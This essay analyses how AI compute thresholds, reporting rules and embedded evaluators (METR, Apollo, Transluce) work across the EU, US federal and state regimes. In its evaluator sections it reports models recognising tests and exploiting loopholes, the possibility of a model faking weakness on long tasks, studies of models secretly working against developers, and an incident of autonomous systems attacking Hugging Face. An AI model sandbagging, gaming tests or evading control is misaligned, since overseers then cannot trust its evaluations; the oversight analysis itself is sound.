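The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions to developers of advanced models covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked OpenAI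 and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents.

None of the reported questions is about compute. But the full requests are not public, and the AI Office may already have the compute figures from notifications or informal talks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes such talks as its first choice for checking compliance and says it has received information from developers since 2025.

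The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission doesn't appear to have published one. Even a list of names would help forecasters, because any model listed because of its compute would have used more than 10^25 FLOP. That would settle some of the least certain entries in Epoch AI's database.

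### Progress outside pretraining

Critics argue that training compute has become a worse guide to ability as developers improve models in other ways. The Commission partly accounts for post-training by including reinforcement learning in the total. But if reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9 per cent. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would then reach 9.9 × 10^24, still below the threshold, although it may reason far better. The form has no separate field for post-training compute, so an official who sees the total might not notice the increase.

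The Act's threshold doesn't cover inference compute, which a model uses while answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training threshold could match models above it by using more inference compute, which "threatens to break this entire approach". It also acknowledges the main limit, which is that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute.

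*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that no existing compute threshold imposes duties on inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. The EU's counting rules address some of these methods, because a developer that starts from existing parameters must include the compute used to train them. The rules don't help when a model is very capable but its total compute, correctly counted, is small.

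Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that the returns to inference vary with the task and the model, and that researchers understand them less well than the returns to training. Several organisations may also run the same AI agent without knowing about one another, so nobody would know how much inference it used in total. A model's developer can't say in advance how much inference customers will use.

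*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. This is more practical because the developer knows how it trained the model. But many reasoning models would qualify, including small companies' models, and the regulator would need details of post-training that the current form covers only in general terms.

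Defenders of the threshold reply that it was never supposed to work alone. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, using criteria that include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users (*Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). This is a good answer to the charge that capable small models escape the law, but a weaker one on timing. A developer has to announce a large run before it starts, whereas the Commission can designate a small model only after learning what it can do, which may be after its release.

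The threshold also covers a larger number of ordinary models each year. On the assumptions used earlier for GPT-6 Astra's chips, a training run passes 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026. Raising it would let officials concentrate on fewer models, but more of the efficient ones would escape the duty to notify. To choose a new threshold sensibly, the Commission would need to know how much compute it now takes to reach a given ability, and the developers' scaling fits are the best evidence on that.

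### Counting models without the developers' figures

If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate its model, but it must first suspect that the model is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Without the developer's figures, it would have to start from the same public estimates as everyone else. An estimate establishes whether a model is above the threshold only if its whole error range falls on one side of it. With Epoch AI's confidence grades, that requires the following.

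| Source of the figure | Clearly below if under | Clearly above if over |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's total, within 30 per cent | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, "Confident" | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, "Likely" | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, "Speculative" | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

Public estimates can identify the largest models, which are far above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They can't settle closer cases such as GPT-4, for which the leaked estimate is about twice the threshold and is graded "Speculative". If a smaller company didn't report a model near the threshold, the Commission would have trouble proving from public evidence that it should have.

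Counts of models have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated compute for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023. The Commission's guidelines normally treat a language model as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI found at least 324 models that probably exceeded this threshold, but only 156 that met its criteria for notable models. Its forecasts used the notable models, so a regulator using them to plan for the 10^23 threshold would have underestimated its workload.

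Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030, it projected 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The scenarios differ in their assumptions about future investment, the number of models released each year and how many of them come close to the largest run. Disclosure of past runs wouldn't settle these assumptions. But if every developer notifies the AI Office, it can at least count the models above 10^25 FLOP today, and it could publish that count without revealing anything about individual models.

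A count based on notifications is only as reliable as the companies' own statements. Uuk reported that in November 2026, three civil-society groups and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. A study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses one method, comparing a compute total calculated from the chips with one calculated from the model's size and data.

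The form contains the figures for this check. Its printed examples, which aren't meant to describe a single model, show how the chip calculation works. They include 400,000 days of work on A100 chips, 200,000 on H100s, and a total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Running at full speed for that long, the chips could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the total would require 86 per cent utilisation, compared with a typical 30 to 50 per cent. A developer that submitted such figures would have to explain them.

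This check works only on runs that developers have declared. For undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now has a reporting tool for whistleblowers, but it still depends on an employee coming forward.

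## The United States: from a federal reporting order to state laws

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the federal government about their largest training runs. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and New York have since passed laws that use the order's compute threshold, but they require documents about risk rather than figures about training.

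### What the federal order required

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) covered "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The Commerce Department was to define which models were subject to reporting. Until it did, companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

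A company developing such a model, or showing that it intended to, had to report its training activities and plans, who owned and held the model's parameters, how it protected them from attack, and the results of its safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

The cluster threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days. Cluster reports would also have given officials an upper limit on any run confined to one site. If a company reported a peak of 2 × 10^20 operations a second and trained for 90 days, the run could not exceed

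(2 × 10^20) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 operations

and at 40 per cent utilisation it would come to about 6 × 10^26.

The reporting order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to study how well American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department therefore had to justify its questions on defence grounds. It argued that arms makers were building AI into aircraft and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know who was developing powerful models and whether those models were reliable and secure.

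The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised this use of a Cold War law and pointed out that worries about discrimination and job losses had also driven the order. That is a fair description of the order as a whole, but the reporting section was narrower. The safety tests it listed covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and models that copy themselves.

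### The proposed quarterly reports

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have had to email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions for the company to answer within 30 days. After filing a notice, a company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

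If the rule had been in force, the bureau could have known about GPT-4.5's training run before it started and about ten months before the model's release. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained the model between about May and September 2024, with at least 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's notice of 15 April 2024 would have had to include any such run planned before 15 October.

Companies needed to include little in the notice. The bureau would have obtained the details through its questions, which had to cover training plans, parameters, safety tests and anything else relevant to safety or national security. Neither the order nor the rule lists training compute totals, data mixtures or scaling fits among the things to report, but the phrase "any ongoing or planned activities related to training" is broad enough to include all three. If a company had forecast a model's abilities from smaller ones, as OpenAI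 did for GPT-4, the bureau could have asked for the forecast.

The rule also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, as in the 6ND formula. A developer that counted the pair as one would have halved its total, so a run of 1.9 × 10^26 operations would have seemed to be below the threshold. But the rule applied the threshold to each training run, whereas the order had applied it to all the compute used to train a model. A developer might therefore have argued that 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 6 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning were separate runs and needed no notice.

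In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The EU's threshold faces the same criticism. Another concern was that the reported information could be stolen. The bureau called it "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

The paperwork was a weaker reason to object. The bureau expected the companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on it, and thought that at most 15 companies might be covered. With 15, that is about 330 hours each, which is little for a company that can afford a run of this size.

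### What became of the reports

The government collected some information through a mandatory survey, which the bureau sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The bureau has not said which companies these were or what they reported, so the public doesn't know whether any of them reported a run above 10^26 operations. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing the information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. In September 2024, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

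This confidentiality protected the companies, but forecasters learned nothing from the reports. The bureau could have published a yearly count of large training runs, as the European Commission could now.

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). This ended the instruction to collect reports and left the proposed rule with no order to implement. The Defense Production Act itself did not change, so a later president could try to use it again to require reports if Congress keeps the Act in force.

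### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act share most of their wording. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York lawmakers rewrote their act to follow California's more closely, and the governor signed the final version in March 2026. The following comparison uses the California text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York text from the New York State Senate (2026).

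Both laws cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning count towards the total, which closes the gap in the federal rule. Most duties apply to large developers, which together with their affiliates have yearly revenue above $500 million.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without human oversight, or the model escaping its developer's control.

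When releasing a new model, every covered developer must also publish a report that lists the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

Some information goes to the state in confidence. Large developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and all covered developers must report serious safety incidents. In California these go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

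| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Schedule for risk summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts |
| Registration | No | Yes, with the names of major owners |
| Section protecting employees | Yes | No |
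| State office can add reporting duties | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Neither law requires a developer to disclose its training compute, data mixture, scaling fits or training logs to the public or the state. The confidential summaries come closest to such disclosure, because they concern models that outsiders may never have seen. But a developer that based its assessment on a scaling fit could report the conclusion and leave out the fit.

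Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These rules have little effect on the disclosure of scaling results, since developers don't have to include them in the documents.

Because developers need not disclose their compute, outsiders can't always tell which models the laws cover. Estimates for GPT-5 ran from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. If OpenAI released a model with similarly uncertain compute today and didn't publish the report required for covered models, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had broken the law. California's legislators seem to have recognized the problem. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change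 the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

New York's registration will help outsiders a little. The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, and each of them should have trained, or begun to train, at least one model above 10^26 operations. The list would be firmer evidence than most public estimates, though it does not have to name the models.

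The New York office can also add reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, so it could ask for compute totals or scaling fits without a new law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the office had opened registration, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and that the state's attorney general had set up a unit to enforce the law.

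### Employees who speak out

SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The developer can't use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

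SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. The people who fit scaling laws and plan training runs often don't have that responsibility. A pretraining researcher whose scaling curve predicted a dangerous ability might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 53 also wouldn't protect an employee who publicly announced a model's compute total, because it covers only disclosures to officials and managers.

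The RAISE Act has no equivalent section. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, includes whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### The first filings

On the three-month schedule, a large developer would have sent California about three risk summaries by December 2026. None appears to have become public, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report from January 2027. It will contain only anonymised, combined information about incidents, so the public may not learn even how many risk summaries the state received.

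The published documents are easier to see, but the law's effect on them is harder to separate from what companies did before, because developers can meet the duty to report on each new model through the system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and safety tests) that many already publish. The main change is that a large developer now risks a penalty if it leaves out a required summary or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

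### Federal attempts to replace the state laws

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he argued that some of these laws interfere with trade between states and called for a national standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration also needed Congress, and sent it recommendations in March 2026.

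In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would override state laws for three years.

Their narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July and became the main federal bill on advanced models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the bill would stop states from passing new laws on frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If that ban also covered new state regulations, New York could lose its chance to require compute figures.

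### The reporting clauses of two federal bills

The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Every covered developer would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of serious incidents, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* explains. The largest companies would also have to let a licensed verification organisation assess their safety practices.

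The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would define incidents more broadly than the California and New York laws do. Under those laws, a developer must report the theft of a model's parameters only if it leads to death or injury. Under the bill, the theft alone would count, and so would losing control of a model. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports.

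A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the compute threshold at least every two years and could raise it, but not lower it. The review would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but too little compute data is public to measure these well. The Under Secretary could also set the format of developers' reports, which might allow the office to ask for compute totals.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. It would have independent evaluators register with Commerce and periodically test developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the main reporting duty would require an evaluator who finds an imminent risk to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack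 or a model evading its developer's controls, and the possible harm would have to exceed $1 billion or 50 deaths or serious injuries.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The reporting clauses support that view on one point. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who expected a danger to arise in the next model, but not imminently, would have no duty to report it within 72 hours, whereas the FRONTIER Act provides for assessment reports whether or not a catastrophe is imminent. Anthropic's clause has the advantages of a short deadline and a report from someone outside the company. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates objected, so the wording may change.

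### One planned run under each arrangement

For now, under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the federal government asks developers to share their most advanced models with it voluntarily before release. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, but the signed order reduced this to 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

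Suppose a company decides in February 2027 to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The run starts on 1 June and lasts three months, and the company releases the model on 1 December.

| Arrangement | When the federal government would hear | What it would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule of 2024 | 15 April | That the company plans a run above 10^26, then answers to the bureau's questions |
| State laws | 1 December, unless a state or an employee passes something on earlier | A public summary of the risk assessment |
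| Executive Order 14409 | About 1 November at the earliest, if the company agrees | What officials can find by testing the finished model |
| FRONTIER Act | 1 December, unless an incident or assessment comes first | The public model report, incidents and verifiers' findings |
| Anthropic's draft | Within 72 hours of an assessment that finds an imminent risk | The risk the evaluator found |

The state laws could get some information to the federal government earlier. California can pass on incident reports and employees' reports, and New York can also pass on the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share such reports through an existing system for financial regulators. But a company would normally submit a summary of risk from internal use after it had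 a model to use, not while it was planning one.

Only the 2024 rule would have required notice before training began. In this example, officials would have had seven and a half months before release, compared with at most 30 days under the current order. They could have asked how much compute the company planned to use, what data it had chosen and what it predicted from its scaling fits. Without those predictions, officials would have learned from a notice of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that a large model was coming, but very little about what it could do.

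## Evaluators with access inside the companies

Under the current federal order, officials would learn about a new model mostly by testing it, as private evaluators do. A test shows how a model did on certain tasks under certain conditions. An evaluator has to know something about the model's training to judge what else it can do or what its successor will do. Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators work inside the companies with access to some records that outsiders lack, and both announced formal arrangements for this in the autumn.

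### What tests miss without the training record

A high score may come partly from memory. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of a test correctly, and that it saw a share q of the questions and answers in training and gets all of those right. Its success rate on the remaining questions is

s = (0.8 − q) / (1 − q)

which is 71 per cent if q is 0.3 and 50 per cent if q is 0.6. Only someone who can search the training data can measure q. An outsider who ran BIG-bench on GPT-4, for example, would have had no sure way to notice that OpenAI had accidentally trained the model on parts of it.

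Evaluators can write new tasks and keep them private so that a model can't memorize the answers, but this doesn't help much if the developer has trained the model on very similar tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, raises this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. She writes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the benchmarks.

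The same uncertainty came up when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to sabotage the company or its users. The argument rested partly on the model being unreliable on long tasks. A model might fake that weakness, but Anthropic said it had trained Opus 4 so hard for reliability that faking would be difficult. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR objected that Anthropic hadn't described this training. If the training consisted mostly of short tasks, the model could still hide its ability on long ones. METR called this a minor issue, since other evidence also pointed to a low risk.

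Evaluators also have to guess how much better a model would do with better prompts, better tools or more attempts. METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and expected that more work on these would raise its scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. Anthropic had found that Opus 4 often made errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought a very expensive set-up, such as running the model 1,000 times and taking the most common answer, might make it reliable on many hour-long software tasks.

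Voting of this kind can raise accuracy substantially. If a model is right 55 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and its errors are independent, the majority of 1,000 attempts is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because real models tend to repeat their mistakes. METR didn't think such a costly set-up would make Opus 4 dangerous. An evaluator with a few weeks and a limited number of tokens mostly can't estimate how much a larger budget would improve a model's performance, whereas a developer can if it has measured how scores rise with inference compute.

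By June 2026, METR was also running out of hard tasks. It tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, but this judgment depended partly on a small amount of extra evidence that Anthropic chose to share.

The Opus 4 review is the best-documented case of a scaling result affecting a safety judgement. METR asked Anthropic how much effective compute had grown between models to help judge whether Opus 4 could be dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and whether the conclusions also covered the newer Opus 4.1. A model trained with only slightly more effective compute than a familiar predecessor is unlikely to have very different abilities.

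Anthropic gave METR a scaling estimate but removed it from the public report. METR thought this was appropriate, and said that the estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. After METR recommended a summary, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared an estimate. The public therefore knows that a scaling figure supported the conclusion, but not whether the figure was 2 or 20, or how large a future model could be before the conclusion stopped applying.

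### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving METR staff "employee-like access". It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

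Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

This access includes data on training compute. For its November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they drew on about 15 interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

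With the compute data, METR was confident that Anthropic's faster progress had not come from faster growth in training compute. Publicly available figures had not settled this question.

Access also let METR correct the impression Anthropic had given in public. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly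 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public can check little of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which Cunningham's team needed to test whether AI research had begun to accelerate itself.

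METR added that another expert might reasonably have interpreted much of the redacted evidence differently. Even the published benchmark analysis depends heavily on judgement. Bot Mutiny gives METR's main result as progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times.

Anthropic had more formal power over some earlier reviews but used it less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. The terms let Anthropic veto or redact the review, but it did neither. Evaluators with deeper access see more that a company wants to keep secret, so readers may not see more of the evidence even if the company promises not to veto the evaluators' reports.

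### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI in September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements with four organisations. The scopes described below come from Transluce and from passages of the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Evaluator | Subject | What it may see |
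|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made in training, monitoring results |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, of the model's attempts at tasks and of monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, including one or more used only internally, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
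| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The models' internal workings |

None of these scopes mentions training compute totals, pretraining data mixtures or scaling fits. METR could get closest to a scaling result, because with checkpoints from different stages of the reinforcement-learning run, it could plot how often the model misbehaves as training continues. To predict misbehavior in the next run from that plot, it would also need to know how much compute had gone into each checkpoint.

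OpenAI can ask evaluators to redact confidential information and to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the most restrictive published condition. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

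### Bank examiners and government institutes

Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the officials whom regulators station inside large banks. Both groups spend long periods inside a company and can question its staff, but METR has less authority. It is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners work for the government, have a legal right to see the bank's records, and belong to an agency that can order the bank to change what it does.

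As part of METR's November assessment, Anthropic agreed to a check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, then dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. A bank, by contrast, can't withdraw its loan records halfway through an examination. But bank regulators keep most examination findings confidential, whereas METR publishes its conclusions and discloses when redactions affect them.

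The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, but they too depend on developers' cooperation. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

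Early checkpoints show whether an ability was still improving when training ended. Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators don't have. But access to finished models and a few checkpoints is less useful than METR's view of Anthropic's compute records for judging how a developer's next model will compare with its last.

### How far outsiders can rely on the findings

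An evaluator that needs a company's permission to work may soften its criticism. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR's record is decent evidence that it will criticise Anthropic in public. METR (2026) wrote of the company's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. But METR agreed that the risk was very low. It had also accepted the main conclusion of the sabotage report, and it later agreed that the risk from the July models was low. Those conclusions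 may well be right, but they don't show how either side would behave if METR decided that a model was too dangerous to keep using.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors in OpenAI's programme had very narrow scopes (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots, but only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

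Evaluators respond to limits on their access partly by reporting them. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's equivalent rights. These rights work best when evaluators know what to ask for, because a team that doesn't know about an internal scaling study can't report that OpenAI refused to show it.

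Apollo also argues that the older arrangement was worse. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders have to trust the evaluators' conclusions. Cotra thinks other scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should be able to form their own views on difficult questions of judgement. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that developers can copy each other's safety methods. That conflicts with Anthropic's wish to avoid helping its competitors.

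The conflict is sharper for scaling results than for most safety evidence because competitors can use scaling results directly. Still, a competitor would learn much less from the rate of algorithmic progress alone than from the methods behind it. Anthropic could probably have let METR publish the rate, unless it would have revealed something that outsiders can't recognize. METR does warn that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

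A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading of the evidence without making the evidence public. Comparing several companies would also help. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which four companies supplied their most capable internal models and private information on the pace of progress. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

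More evaluators would also give attackers more places to steal the information from. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this risk by giving embedded staff company devices, which makes it easier to keep compute records on the companies' own systems.

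## Proposals for confidential reporting to governments

Evaluators inside AI companies see training records by invitation. Several researchers have proposed that developers also report to governments, which would keep the most sensitive details secret from the public. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) starts from a promise sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess risks before and during training, and to share details too sensitive for the public with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The companies didn't specify which details they would share or when they would share them.

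### Who would report what

Belfield suggests that developers report before each large training run. They would give the expected dates, planned compute, expected level of capability, and a description of the data, including whether it contains biological sequences. They would also describe the computing cluster, its security, and how much time evaluators will have. Companies already have all this information, so compiling it would cost little compared with the run.

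*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides information by who should receive it. Only governments would learn about an upcoming training run's architecture, compute, data and training methods. Independent experts and other developers would also receive safety test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards, but a developer would have to contribute reports to receive any. Some of the team that designed the scheme worked at Google DeepMind, a large developer. The paper does not specify when reports should be due.

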